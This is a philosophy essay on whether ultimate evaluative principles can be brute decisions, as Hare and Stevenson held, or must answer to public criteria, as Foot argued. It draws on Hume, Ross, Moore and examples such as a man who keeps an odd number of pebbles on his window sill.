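# Whether basic values can be unexplained or must answer to shared criteria

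## Where reasons for valuing something come to an end

When people explain why they value something, they usually point to something else that they value. A woman might value her job for the salary and the salary for what it buys. Most philosophers accept that such a chain has to stop somewhere. A basic evaluative principle is an evaluation that a person does not derive from any other evaluation and at which she stops giving reasons.

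Philosophers disagree about what can end a chain of reasons for valuing something. R. M. Hare, a mid-twentieth-century Oxford philosopher, held that ultimate principles are decisions. His critic Philippa Foot replied that evaluative words carry public criteria, standards that belong to the shared concept and that no speaker can set alone. Both accept that reasons run out, but they disagree about whether reasons can end at a brute principle, one with no further reason behind it and no background of facts, purposes or practices that would let other people see why something could be valued.

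### Hume's regress

The classic illustration comes from David Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the first appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to keep his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. Hume thinks the man could never give a reason for hating pain. The man might also say that he wants health because he needs it for his work, that he wants the work because it brings in money, and that he wants money because it is the instrument of pleasure. Hume thinks it is absurd to ask for a reason beyond that.

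The questions must stop somewhere. Exercise matters to this man only because health does. Earlier in the appendix, Hume observes that if we were wholly indifferent to an end, we would be indifferent to the means to it too. So if the man wanted everything only for the sake of something else, as he wants exercise, he would have no reason to care about any of it. Hume adds that the series cannot go on to infinity, with one thing always the reason for desiring another, so something must be desirable on its own account.

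Hume does not ask whether the chain of reasons could form a circle, though this gap is perhaps not serious. Somebody might exercise for the sake of health and want health so that he can go on playing tennis. No want in that loop is basic, since each depends on another. But the questioner can still ask why the man cares about the loop as a whole, which returns him to the point where Hume says reasons end.

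The regress shows that every chain of reasons ends, but not that all chains end in the same place. Hume's two chains end in the avoidance of pain and in pleasure, and in the next paragraph he adds virtue to the things desirable for themselves. The regress also doesn't limit what can serve as an ending. Hume's example is persuasive because every reader already knows why a person would stop at pain or pleasure.

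Hume holds that the chain of reasons stops at ultimate ends, which appeal to human sentiment and do not depend on the intellect. This is a claim about reasons, which differ from causes. A physiologist could explain much about why the man hates pain, and Hume himself appeals to the structure of human nature to explain why we feel as we do. Such explanations tell us how the man came to hate pain, but they do not give him a reason for hating it.

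In the appendix, Hume treats finding out which actions are useful, and to whom, as entirely a matter of reason, but he denies that reason can produce approval or blame by itself. This supports the warning in *Hume's Ethics* (2023) against concluding, as some readers have, that he gives reason no role in deciding how to live.

### Three things that "unexplained" can mean

Saying that no further reason supports a principle is different from saying that the principle is arbitrary. The two claims are easy to confuse, partly because the word "unexplained" covers at least three different conditions.

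A principle is *underived* if the person who holds it does not get it from another principle. The regress establishes only that some principles are underived, and this is true outside ethics too. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill points out that medicine is good because it leads to health, but that nobody can prove in the same way that health is good. He later adds that the first premises of knowledge, like those of conduct, cannot be proved by reasoning, although we can appeal to the senses in matters of fact.

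A principle may instead be unexplained because somebody *offers it without a reason*. This depends on what the speaker says, or is able to say, and not on whether the principle is underived. A nurse who tells a visitor to wash his hands before he enters the ward may give no reason, yet her rule follows from the aim of not spreading infection. Conversely, Mill thinks an ultimate end is underived but denies that we must accept or reject it by "blind impulse, or arbitrary choice". He thinks that considerations can still move the intellect one way or the other, and he is willing to call this proof in a larger sense of the word. G. E. Moore also thought that basic claims about the good are underived, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy*, he regarded any attempt to argue for them from other propositions as a sign of "confusion".

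The remaining condition is that a principle may *lack any background that shows its point*. Suppose a man holds that one ought to keep an odd number of pebbles on one's window sill. He doesn't think it brings luck or looks nice, the pebbles commemorate nobody, and he belongs to no sect that cares about them. Without any such background to help, a listener can tell exactly what the man values but has no idea why anyone would value it.

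Promise-keeping shows that a principle can be underived without being in the same position as the one about pebbles. The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross discusses the example in "What Makes Right Acts Right?", a chapter of *The Right and the Good* (1930). He notices that when an ordinary person keeps a promise because he thinks he ought to, he is usually thinking of the promise he made and not of the consequences of keeping it. Ross accepts this reasoning. A promise creates what he calls a prima facie duty, meaning that keeping it would be our duty if no other morally significant feature of the act counted against it. He also argues that this duty does not come from a more general duty to do good. Suppose I could produce equal amounts of good by keeping my promise and by helping someone to whom I had promised nothing. If producing good were all that mattered, I would have no reason to prefer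 either, but Ross thinks it plain that I ought to keep the promise.

Ross holds that the principle of keeping promises is not derived from anything more basic, yet it isn't baffling. One person gives her word, another makes plans that rely on it, and almost everyone is familiar with this practice. Ross says there is "nothing arbitrary" about the prima facie duties, because each rests on a definite circumstance of evident moral significance.

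Even if we see the point of keeping promises by thinking about reliance and planning, the duty to keep them may not derive from the value of reliance and planning. Thomas Hurka's *Common Themes from Sidgwick to Ewing*, a study of the British school to which Ross belonged, reports a relevant argument from Ross's colleague H. A. Prichard. Prichard argued that anyone who derives the duty to keep promises from a duty to promote the good has replaced it with a different duty, since what explains a duty shows what that duty fundamentally is. On this view, facts about reliance can help an outsider see why a promise might matter, but the person who keeps her promise still does so because she promised. In other cases, it may be harder to separate showing the point of a principle from deriving it. Hurka himself thinks that Ross stopped too soon, and that we can analyse promising further as the transfer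 of a right from one person to another. If so, promise-keeping is not basic, and some principle about rights probably is instead. The example requires only that Ross's position be coherent, which it seems to be.

Whether a principle is "basic" depends on its place in somebody's thinking. Moore held that right acts are those that produce the most good, so for him the duty to keep promises derived from that principle. But his reasons also come to an end. According to Hurka, the school's consequentialists would have had no answer to why we ought to promote other people's happiness, except that we ought to.

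### Unexplained truths and unexplained commitments

Asking why a principle is true differs from asking why somebody holds it. Moore draws this distinction carefully in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, the fifth chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He explains that we do not infer a self-evident proposition from any other, and that there is no reason why it is true. He adds that its seeming true to us does not make it true. That may cause us to assert it, and may justify us in doing so, but it is only a reason for holding the proposition, not a reason why the proposition is true. His example is the claim that pleasure is the only good. He thinks that this is false and that nothing further makes it false, but he still has a reason for calling it false, which is that its falsehood is evident to him.

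Moore thinks he has found a truth that has no explanation, but his commitment to it does have one. Conversely, a schoolboy may feel sure that the angles of any triangle add up to two right angles without having seen a proof or being able to say what convinced him. His commitment is then unexplained, even though the truth has an explanation. Neither the man with the pebbles nor anyone else can explain his commitment, and whether any truth corresponds to it is a separate question. Someone who thinks that ultimate principles are decisions will say that there is only the commitment to discuss.

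Ross agrees with Moore. He holds that the basic prima facie duties are self-evident in the way that mathematical axioms are, and that we learn them in a similar way. A child finds that two matches and two matches make four, then that the same is true of balls on a wire, and eventually sees that it is in the nature of two and two to make four. Likewise, we see that it would be right, other things being equal, to keep one particular promise and then another, and with enough maturity we grasp the general principle. Ross claims certainty only for these general principles. When duties conflict, he thinks we have only a probable opinion about what to do. He also describes the moral order as part of the fundamental nature of the universe. On this account, a person who decided that promises create no claim on her would be mistaken.

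"Self-evident" is a technical term here, distinct from "obvious". Matt Bedke, in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, gives the example that one man can be both the father and the grandfather of the same child, which is self-evident but may take a moment's thought. It is obvious that a heavy object will fall when I drop it, but this is not self-evident, since we know it from experience. Bedke adds that a self-evident proposition needs no argument but may still have one. Ross wrote in one place that such propositions cannot be proved, and Bedke thinks he should have stuck to the weaker claim that they need no proof.

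Stratton-Lake, in *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding*, reports the contemporary philosopher Robert Audi's view that adequately understanding a self-evident proposition justifies us in believing it but does not compel us to. So a person might fully understand what it means to say that promises bind, and still not believe it. If Ross is right, she has missed a truth, but she has not necessarily misused a word.

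Ross concedes in a footnote that he cannot prove the principle to readers who do not see it, and can only ask them to reflect again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) objects that people disagree a good deal about what is self-evident, and that Ross's reliance on the convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people risks parochialism. Ross attributed much moral disagreement to different circumstances or factual beliefs, though he did not claim that this explains all of it. He also appealed to moral progress, but the entry argues that this is unconvincing because ethics, unlike science, has no independent way of checking progress.

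That seems a fair objection to Ross's confidence, but it would not turn his principles into matters of choice, since people can fail to settle a question that has an answer. A more awkward consequence is that the man with the pebbles could call his own principle self-evident. The school had a partial defence in the tests that Henry Sidgwick, its earliest member, set for supposed intuitions. An intuition had to be clear, consistent with others, more than an echo of common opinion, and shared by other people. Hurka argues that Sidgwick's successors accepted the same tests. The pebble principle fails the last one badly, which is evidence that the principle is false, but does not show that the man's claim is meaningless or insincere.

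### Four charges against a bizarre principle

People who find the pebble principle absurd may have quite different complaints in mind. Four of them recur in the literature:

1. It is not a *moral* principle, whatever else it may be.
2. It is not an evaluation at all. The man utters the word "ought", but he is not using it to evaluate anything.
3. Nobody could want such a thing, at least not for its own sake and with nothing more to be said.
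4. Holding the principle is irrational.

The first two objections concern the concepts of a moral principle and an evaluation, so a critic who makes them has to explain something about how evaluative words work. The claim that nobody could want such a thing is about the limits of desire, and a critic could press it against a man who had never used the word "ought". A critic who calls the man irrational needs a standard of rationality that the man fails to meet.

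If moral principles are a kind of evaluation, then anything that is not an evaluation is not a moral principle. The converse fails, because rules of etiquette and judgements about wine are evaluations that few people would call moral. The other inferences all need an extra premise. Suppose a critic shows that the man is not really evaluating anything when he says "ought". He may still want his pebbles, as people want many things they would not call good, unless wanting something involves seeing it as good in some way. Philosophers have defended that thesis, but it needs a separate argument. Or suppose that nobody could want an odd number of pebbles for its own sake. Whether someone could still judge that there ought to be an odd number depends on whether a sincere evaluation has to engage the will, and philosophers disagree about that too.

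The charge of irrationality is hard to combine with the second and third charges. A critic who calls the man irrational for holding his principle has to allow that he holds it, and therefore that it is a genuine evaluation a person could have. The critic cannot also be right that the man values nothing. Nor does irrationality show that a principle is not moral, since a moral principle can be foolish.

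Ross would probably have made a simpler objection than any of these, that the principle is false. That objection presupposes that the man has made an evaluation that could be false, so it doesn't support a critic who says he has made none.

Hume's regress bears more directly on the charge of irrationality than on the other objections. If nobody can give a reason for hating pain, then lacking a reason cannot by itself make a basic principle irrational, or hating pain would be irrational too. A critic would have to find some other fault, perhaps a conflict with the man's other values or a false belief behind the principle. The regress does not settle whether "ought" and "good" have public criteria that the pebble principle fails to meet.

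## Ultimate principles as decisions: Stevenson and Hare

The man with the pebbles can break the public criteria for "ought" only if such criteria exist. Charles Stevenson, an American philosopher, and R. M. Hare both gave accounts of moral language in which facts alone never commit anyone to a moral conclusion. If either was right, a person can be informed and consistent while holding basic principles that nobody else shares.

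### Stevenson on facts and attitudes

Stevenson defended emotivism, the theory that moral words mainly express the speaker's attitudes and influence those of other people. In a passage that Woodhouse (1971) quotes in *Conventional Morality*, Stevenson writes that the major use of ethical judgements is "not to indicate facts, but to create an influence". He allowed that moral words can also convey beliefs, but thought this was secondary.

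Suppose Ben is about to take a bicycle left unlocked outside a shop, and his sister tells him that it belongs to a cleaner who rides it to her night shifts. On Stevenson's account, this information supports "you ought not to take it" only by causing Ben to disapprove of taking it. Foot (1958), in *Moral Arguments*, points out that moral argument will break down whenever the same beliefs lead to different attitudes in different people, and that complete agreement about the facts will not then settle the dispute. For Stevenson, Ben might believe everything his sister says and feel nothing, without making any mistake in reasoning.

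Emotivism therefore leaves room for brute principles, since anything could be the object of an attitude. But it makes reasons look too much like other influences. A sad song might change Ben's attitude as effectively as the truth about the cleaner. Stevenson could say that only the truth works by changing a belief, but on his theory the belief still doesn't make disapproval the right response.

Hare disliked this part of the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he thought the emotivists had confused what we do *in* using moral language with what we do *by* using it. Ben's sister can tell him to leave the bicycle alone without getting him to do so, and her words mean the same either way. Hare (1952), in *The Language of Morals*, also complains that Stevenson says very little about someone asking what attitude to adopt himself. If Ben is alone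 outside the shop, he has nobody to influence, but he still has to work out what he ought to do.

### A moral argument, step by step

Hare's alternative, prescriptivism, is the view that moral judgements are universal prescriptions that guide choice, whatever their content. A statement is prescriptive if it entails at least one imperative, either alone or together with factual statements. "I ought not to take this bicycle" entails "Let me not take it". On Hare's view, Ben sincerely accepts the first only if he also accepts the second, which normally means intending to leave the bicycle where it is.

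Hare models moral reasoning on Aristotle's practical syllogism, in which a principle and a fact together yield a decision. Ben's reasoning would go like this:

1. *Major premise (evaluative):* One ought not to steal.
2. *Minor premise (factual):* Taking this bicycle would be stealing.
3. *Conclusion:* I ought not to take this bicycle.

If Ben accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion, he contradicts himself. The facts now bear on the conclusion through ordinary logic, whatever feelings they cause in him.

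Hare insists on keeping evaluation out of the minor premise, so that we can check whether it is true without making a value judgement. "Stealing" must therefore mean something like taking another person's property without permission. If it meant taking property *wrongly*, Ben could agree that one ought not to steal but deny that this was stealing, which would leave the original disagreement unresolved.

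The minor premise alone is not enough. Woodhouse quotes Hare's rule that no imperative conclusion follows validly from premises that include no imperative. If Ben's sister says only "but it belongs to somebody", she is relying on an unstated major premise, and Ben can ask her to defend it. She might offer another syllogism: one ought not to do things that stop people from planning their lives, stealing does this, so one ought not to steal. Ben can then ask why other people's plans matter. Any answer will contain another principle, which he can also question.

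This resembles Hume's regress of wants, although Hare doesn't think that justification always moves from one principle to a more general one. We can defend an act by citing a principle or by citing what would have happened otherwise, and we can defend a principle by describing the effects of following it. A complete justification of Ben's decision would include all of this, and Hare concludes that it would have to specify the entire way of life the decision belongs to. Nobody can do this in practice, though he thinks the great religions have come closest, especially those with examples of people who lived by their teachings.

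Suppose Ben's sister somehow manages it, and Ben still asks why he should live like that. Hare says she has no further answer, because anything she could add is already in the specification. Ben has to make up his own mind. If he rejects this way of life, Hare tells him to accept some other one and try to live by it. Hare says the sting is in this last demand, presumably because rejecting a way of life in an argument is much easier than living by a different one.

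### How a decision can establish a principle

Hare thinks people can form principles by making decisions, although we usually consult our principles in order to decide. He imagines a clairvoyant who knows every effect of every action open to him but has no principles. Asked why he chose as he did, the man might say that he just felt like it and could choose differently next time. In one sense, that choice is arbitrary. But if he says he was trying to avoid certain effects, Hare thinks he has begun to form a principle, because choosing something for being of a certain kind means treating that kind of thing as something to choose. If Ben leaves the bicycle because its owner would be stranded, he has started to act on a principle against stranding people. He needn't have put it into words, or hold it for ever.

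Most people inherit principles and revise them as they go. Hare compares this to learning to drive. A learner knows the rule that he should always signal before stopping. When a child jumps out in front of the car, the learner keeps both hands on the wheel instead, and from then on he accepts the rule with an exception for emergencies. Hare calls this a decision of principle, even though the driver makes it in an instant. He thinks moral principles are built up over many generations rather than invented by each person, and that anyone who has to start from the beginning deserves pity.

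Hare also uses learning to offer a rival explanation of the convictions on which Ross relied. A driver knows when to change gear without thinking about it, but nobody supposes that he has a special faculty of intuition. Hare says that we have moral intuitions because we have learnt how to behave, and that people who learnt to behave differently have different intuitions. This explanation is not decisive, since children also learn arithmetic from their teachers, yet there are truths of arithmetic. Hare's better point is that people hold quite different principles just as firmly, though Ross could attribute some of the difference to disagreement about facts.

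Hare had another argument against starting from self-evident principles. In a 1950 essay quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that accepting "Never tell lies" is harder than deciding whether to tell one particular lie. Someone who can't decide about one lie can hardly decide about countless lies in circumstances she knows nothing about. This is a good argument against anyone who thinks we begin with the general rule, but it has less force against Ross, who thinks we begin with particular cases.

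### Whether the final decision is arbitrary

Hare denies that the choice of a whole way of life is arbitrary. He calls it "the most well-founded of decisions", because the person making it has considered everything it could be based on. He adds that calling it arbitrary would be like calling a complete description of the universe unfounded because no further fact was left to confirm it.

Hare is clearly right if an arbitrary decision is one that somebody makes without considering what he is choosing, as when he tosses a coin. But suppose that Ben and his sister hear the same complete account of a life that respects property. She accepts it, while he chooses a life in which people take what they can get. Both have considered everything, so both decisions are as well founded as a decision can be, even though each rejects the other's choice. "Well-founded" here seems to mean only "fully informed",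 not that the considerations favour one choice over the other.

The comparison with the universe doesn't help much. A complete description of the universe is correct if it matches the universe, but on Hare's account nothing could make an ultimate decision correct in the same way.

Hare could reply that his critic is asking for something impossible. Any further consideration in favour of Ben's sister's choice would already be part of the specification, so Ben would have heard it. This seems to me a strong reply to anyone who says Ben has overlooked a reason. But a principle chosen with full information can still be brute. The man with the pebbles could describe his whole life to us, including every effect of keeping an odd number of pebbles on the sill, and we might still be no closer to seeing why anybody would choose that life.

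### Why Hare left the content open

Hare refused to build particular standards into the meaning of moral words partly because he wanted moral judgements to guide action. In *Freedom and Reason*, Hare (1963) remarks that a man who wholeheartedly accepts a moral rule is likely to live differently, not merely talk differently. If "stealing is wrong" meant only that stealing meets certain shared criteria, Ben could agree and then ask what that had to do with him.

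People often admit that they ought to do something and then don't do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this everyone's first objection to prescriptivism. Hare initially replied that such people may be psychologically unable to act, or may be using "ought" without its full prescriptive meaning. The first might be true of an addict, and the second of someone who says without much conviction that he ought to write to his aunt. His reply is less convincing if Ben thinks that stealing is wrong, could easily walk away, and rides off on the bicycle feeling guilty. If our only evidence that Ben didn't fully mean "ought" is that he took the bicycle, no example could count against the theory. Hare later accepted that different things go wrong in different cases.

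The philosopher Peter Geach raised a more technical objection. Ben's sister might say, "If stealing is wrong, then getting somebody else to steal is wrong." She has not told anyone not to steal, and an imperative makes no sense after "if". Yet "stealing is wrong" must mean the same thing there as it does alone, or she couldn't combine it with the conditional to conclude that getting somebody else to steal is wrong. Hare replied that the "if" clause keeps the imperative mood but drops the speaker's endorsement. He also regarded such conditionals as rules that permit us to infer one prescription from another, so we need not ask what fact would make them true. Philosophers still disagree about whether any reply of this kind works. If none does, moral judgements are probably not prescriptions of Hare's sort, but we still wouldn't know which things people can intelligibly value.

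Hare also wanted his theory to allow for moral reformers. He describes a generation whose principles are so settled that people follow them without thinking. Then a long war or an industrial revolution changes the conditions of life, and their sons find that the old rules no longer serve. Some of the sons rebel, rejecting those rules and proposing others. If they sincerely try to live by the new principles, he says, they are carrying out a moral experiment, which may end in disaster or may lead later generations to remember them as great teachers. If "wrong" simply meant "contrary to the accepted code", reformers could not call that code wrong without contradicting themselves.

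This is a good reason to deny that the accepted code fixes the meaning of "wrong", but it doesn't show that nothing does. A reformer who attacks slavery because of what slaves suffer is appealing to something that most of her opponents already care about in other settings. She needs to be free to reject the code, but she doesn't need to be free to moralise about pebbles. Hare expected successful new principles to look rather like the old ones, since the world changes slowly in the respects that matter most to morality. He saw this as a fact about the world, not a rule for using the word "wrong".

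Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism*, which discusses a book by Hare's son, reports that Hare cared throughout his life about whether different cultures and generations could talk to each other about morality. He therefore distinguished the meaning of a word like "good" from the criteria people use to apply it. Suppose people in one society call a man good if he avenges every insult to his family, and a visitor says that good men forgive. If the criteria were part of the meaning, the two sides would be talking about different things. On Hare's account, both sides use "good" to commend, so they disagree about which men to commend. Hare accuses philosophers who tie moral judgements to a fixed content of making "verbal legislation do the work of moral thought".

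### Universal principles and the fanatic

Hare did place one formal restriction on moral principles, which he called universalizability. If I judge that somebody ought to do something, I commit myself to the same judgement about anyone else in a relevantly similar situation. The principle behind my judgement cannot mention particular individuals, but it can be as detailed as I like. "Always give true evidence on oath" is less general than "Always tell the truth", but both are universal. So Ben may allow exceptions to the rule against stealing, provided none depends on his being Ben.

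The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Hare's best-known example, from *Freedom and Reason*. A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. The law allows creditors to imprison their debtors. If B says that he *ought* to imprison A, he commits himself to a principle about what creditors ought to do, which implies that C ought to imprison B. B is probably unwilling to prescribe that. Hare thought the argument would still have force if B owed nothing, because B would have to accept "Let me be put into prison if I am ever in A's situation".

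The same reasoning applies to Ben if he says that he ought to take the bicycle because he needs it more than its owner does. He must then agree that other people ought to take his things when they need them more, and he probably won't. But the argument works only because Ben wants to keep his things. It fails against the man with the pebbles, who would be delighted for everyone to follow his principle. Ben can also avoid the argument by dropping the word "ought" and just taking the bicycle.

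Hare conceded in *Freedom and Reason* that there was another way out. He called someone who takes it a fanatic, a person so committed to an impersonal ideal that he will disregard his own interests for its sake. One fanatic might think that debtors deserve a hard time, and accept that he should go to prison if he falls into debt himself. Another might think that careless owners deserve to lose their property, and not complain when somebody takes the bicycle he left unlocked. Such people are consistent and may know all the facts, and in 1963 Hare had no further argument against them.

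### The narrower choice in *Moral Thinking*

By the time of *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare believed that he could deal with nearly all fanatics. In outline, his new argument ran as follows:

1. Anyone who asks whether people ought to do something must ask whether she can prescribe it for every similar situation, whichever position in it she might occupy.
2. To imagine being in someone else's position is to give that person's preferences weight as if they were her own.
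3. She must therefore give equal weight to equally strong preferences, no matter whose they are.
4. She can rationally accept only those principles that she would still prescribe after weighing everyone's preferences in this way.

The result is a form of utilitarianism on which we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. Ideals count as preferences and get no extra weight for being ideals. Hare admitted that somebody could really prefer going to prison to seeing debtors treated leniently, but he thought this improbable. He thought it more likely that the fanatic hadn't given enough weight to the interests he would have as a debtor. Hare also regarded putting one's ideal ahead of stronger or more widespread preferences as a kind of egoism.

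This leaves people much less to decide. The man with the pebbles can go on wanting everyone to keep an odd number, and his preference still counts. But if his neighbours' dislike of this is stronger overall, he can't rationally maintain that they *ought* to do it. Hare hadn't changed his mind about public criteria, because he claimed to derive the restriction from the logic of "ought" and "I", and he put no limit on what people can prefer. He also thought that anyone could escape the restriction by making no moral judgements.

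Much of the argument depends on the second step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the example of Napoleon, who very much wanted to win his battle. His wanting to win is a fact about him, and it isn't clear why someone who imagines being Napoleon should have to prescribe his victory, even other things being equal. Hare answered, surprisingly, that the word "I" is partly prescriptive, so supposing that I am Napoleon already involves siding with his preferences to some extent. The entry also raises the question of how Hare could prove that the logic of "ought" and "I" leads to equal weighting.

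The entry also notes that Hare never settled which preferences count. People have preferences about what their neighbours eat or do in bed, even when they will never find out. Hare sometimes seems committed to counting these preferences, and at other times he asks only for impartiality between people's interests. If the meanings of two words generated a precise moral theory, one would expect them to answer this question. I think these objections are serious enough that Hare's earlier position is safer for a prescriptivist, even though it again allows a fanatic to hold his principles consistently.

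### Limits on what people can want or commend

Some critics would say that Hare goes wrong well before this point, because there are limits on what anyone can want or commend. Elizabeth Anscombe, another Oxford philosopher, had doubted that a person could want a saucer of mud without being able to say anything about why. Foot argued that not just anything can count as a moral principle. In *Descriptivism*, first given as a British Academy Philosophical Lecture for 1963, Hare (1969) attacks the wider view that factual criteria can fix the meaning of moral words. He compares philosophical mistakes to dandelions, which come back every year however carefully one digs them up, and says that the best tool is still "the old fork invented by Hume", presumably Hume's separation of "ought" from "is".

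A prescriptivist can apply this dilemma to the claim that nobody could want a saucer of mud for its own sake. If the claim is a generalisation about human beings, it could well be true, but creatures with different wants could still commend different things, and they would still be using "good" to commend them. If the claim is about how we use the word "want", we could refuse to apply the word to the man with the pebbles, but he would go on counting them, urging us to do the same and feeling guilty when he lost one. Our refusal would not change his attitude or give him a reason to abandon it.

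This is a reasonable answer to someone who tries to reach a moral conclusion from facts alone. It is less effective against a critic who doubts that the man is commending anything, because the separation of "ought" from "is" applies only once we know which remarks are evaluations. On Hare's account, to make an evaluation the man must accept the imperative that follows from his principle, act on it when he can, and prescribe it for everyone. The man with the pebbles can do all of that, but Foot thought it was still not enough to make his remark an evaluation.

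## Evaluative words have public criteria: Foot's argument

Hare describes a man who listens to everything his opponent says and then simply rejects the conclusion. Foot asks how he can do this. Nobody would describe an argument about the shape of the earth as one man hearing all the evidence and then asking why he should believe the earth is round. We would ask what he made of the evidence, and Foot finds it remarkable that moral philosophers thought this question out of place in ethics.

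A man is safe from criticism if he has given any evidence his claim needs and dealt with any evidence against it. According to both Stevenson and Hare, he can always do this in ethics, because he decides which facts are relevant. Stevenson lets him count whatever happens to move him as a reason, and Hare lets him deny the principle that makes his opponent's facts relevant. Foot calls this the "private enterprise theory" of moral criteria. She thinks a man cannot decide for himself what is evidence of wrongness, just as he cannot decide what is evidence of inflation or a brain tumour.

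### The argument about "rude"

Foot begins with a word that has little to do with morality. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. "Rude" is an evaluative word. It expresses disapproval, people use it to discourage behaviour, and someone who calls an act rude implies that she would avoid it, other things being equal.
2. The word applies only to behaviour that causes offence by indicating a lack of respect. Sometimes this depends on convention, as when a man keeps his hat on in someone else's house. Pushing a person out of the way is disrespectful without any convention.
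3. Suppose a man agrees that an act causes this kind of offence but denies that it is rude. We will ask him what *would* be rude. If he answers "walking slowly up to a front door", and doesn't believe that this offends anyone, he has given up the usual criteria and the concept along with them. He can say "I think this rude", but he doesn't think it rude.
4. So anyone who discusses whether behaviour is rude must use the same criteria as everybody else, and he cannot accept that an act causes this kind of offence while denying that it is rude.
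5. If accepting one statement is inconsistent with denying another, the first entails the second. Whether an act causes this kind of offence is a question of fact, so a factual premise here entails an evaluative conclusion.

Foot compares the man in step 3 to someone who says he is sitting on a pile of hay and offers as evidence that the thing has four wooden legs and a hard wooden back. We wouldn't say he has an unusual belief about hay.

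An emotivist might object that "rude" gets its meaning from an attitude, so a man with the right attitude to slow walking does think it rude. Foot replies that the attitude itself involves a belief about offence. The man could scold children for walking slowly, but he couldn't apologise for his own slow walking, since he would have to admit that it had offended nobody. Foot adds that the man can't accept that an act is offensive and then refuse to call it rude because he doesn't yet have the right feeling, since "evidence is not a sort of medicine" taken in the hope that it will work.

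Hare could make a more serious objection. He held that evaluations entail imperatives and that facts alone never do. If causing offence entails being rude, and being rude entails "Let me not do this", then anyone who admits that he is causing offence has already accepted an imperative to stop. A boor who cheerfully admits it seems to be a counterexample. Foot allows, for the sake of argument, that evaluations have some special feature of this sort, but says that nobody has proved that premises without the feature can't entail a conclusion with it. This is a fair point about proof, but the boor still gives her reason to say that an act can be rude without the person who does it accepting any reason to stop, which is close to what she said in 1972.

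Her condition may also not be purely factual. Suppose a colonel takes offence because a waiter looked him in the eye. Most of us would deny that the waiter was rude, and Foot could agree, because the look didn't indicate any lack of respect. But to settle what indicates disrespect, we may have to judge how much deference a colonel can expect from a waiter, and that seems to be an evaluation. Foot's main claim doesn't depend on this point, because she says she is chiefly concerned with whether facts count as *evidence* for evaluations, and only secondarily with whether they entail them. The colonel and the waiter may never agree, but both have to argue about respect, and neither can support his case with unrelated facts such as the colour of the tablecloth.

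Foot thinks a man can admit that an act causes offence and still refuse to call it rude only if he rejects the whole practice of praising and blaming people for their manners. A person might not want to use a concept such as rudeness at all, so this refusal is different from refusing to say of prunes what one has already said of dried plums. Arguments with him about what is rude couldn't break down, because they would never begin. But if he accepts the question "Is this rude?", he has to accept the rules for answering it.

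### From rudeness to duty and virtue

Foot thinks that moral words lose their meaning without some set of criteria, as "rude" does without offence. She mentions Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher, who said that "ought" and "right" have a meaning only when used together with the principle of utility, though she doesn't insist on that principle. She doesn't know what anyone could mean by calling an act a duty without attempting to show why it matters whether people do it. The speaker has to be willing to face questions such as "What harm does it do?" and "Why is it important?"

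Foot makes the same claim about virtue. In her view, a man who says a trait is a virtue because of the harm it does isn't even a moral eccentric, just as the man at the front door doesn't have strange views about rudeness.

If Hare's formal tests were enough, a moral principle could have any content. Foot imagines people who forbid one another to run round trees left-handed or to look at hedgehogs by moonlight. They keep these rules, apply them to everyone and feel bound to urge them on others, but they admit that the rules are pointless. Foot finds it very hard to accept that one of these rules could be a basic moral principle about which nothing more need be said, as the formal view allows.

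Now suppose that these people believe a hedgehog will abandon her young if anyone watches her by moonlight. A visitor can see why they might forbid watching her, and could dispute the rule by finding out how hedgehogs behave. The belief is presumably false, which would make the rule mistaken. It would still be a moral rule, because Foot requires only an attempt, successful or not, to show that something matters.

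In this version the hedgehog rule follows from a wider principle against cruelty, but Foot's condition doesn't require every duty to be derived from a wider principle. Ross's duty to keep promises would meet the condition because anybody can explain why keeping one's word matters, even if Ross is right that the duty doesn't derive from the harm done by breaking a promise. Foot's argument therefore counts against brute moral principles but not against those that are merely underived.

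Foot's case about duty and virtue is weaker than her case about "rude", where she could state the condition for using the word. She says that duty and virtue are undoubtedly connected with harm, benefit and importance, but that these connections need very patient investigation. She gives no argument that would force a reader who can make sense of a pointless duty to give up that idea, although it is hard to say what such a reader has understood.

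Foot argues that we can't each decide what to count as harm. She considers a man, described by Hare, who holds simply that torture is permissible, not that it is a necessary evil in wartime, which would be an ordinary moral argument. He must answer the objection that torture harms people. If he says that pain is good for them in the long run, he must show what the benefits are, and he can't choose what counts as a benefit any more than he could choose what counts as harm. If he says that he only counts harm to himself, he has changed the subject. Foot compares him to a committee member who says that a policy would be "the best thing to do" and announces afterwards that he meant best for himself.

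### Pride and the clasped hands

In "Moral Beliefs", a paper of 1958–59, Foot attacked two assumptions that Hare and Stevenson shared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) sets them out:

- What counts as evidence for one person's evaluation doesn't depend on what anybody else counts as evidence.
- A person can always refuse to draw an evaluative conclusion, even from evidence that other people regard as decisive.

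Someone who accepts the second assumption could admit that a man defended his family against a fearsome attacker and still decline to praise him for courage. They would use the word "courageous" only in inverted commas, to report what other people call courageous.

Foot's argument against the idea that everyone chooses his own evidence starts from pride. We are proud of what we see as our own and as some sort of achievement or advantage. Suppose a gardener is proud because he believes his pumpkin has won first prize, but then learns that the winning pumpkin was somebody else's. He may still feel pleased with the day, but he can't intelligibly go on being proud of having won. Similarly, it would make no sense for a man to be proud of laying one hand on the other three times in an hour, but if he has had a stroke and this is the first time in months that he has managed it, his pride is easy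 to understand. The movement is the same in both cases, and the warm feeling may be too. Foot concludes that "even feelings are logically vulnerable to facts".

Pride depends on what the person believes about the facts. The gardener's pride made sense while he thought he had won, even though he was mistaken. The limit is on how someone must see a thing to be proud of it, which leaves room for much error and some very odd opinions.

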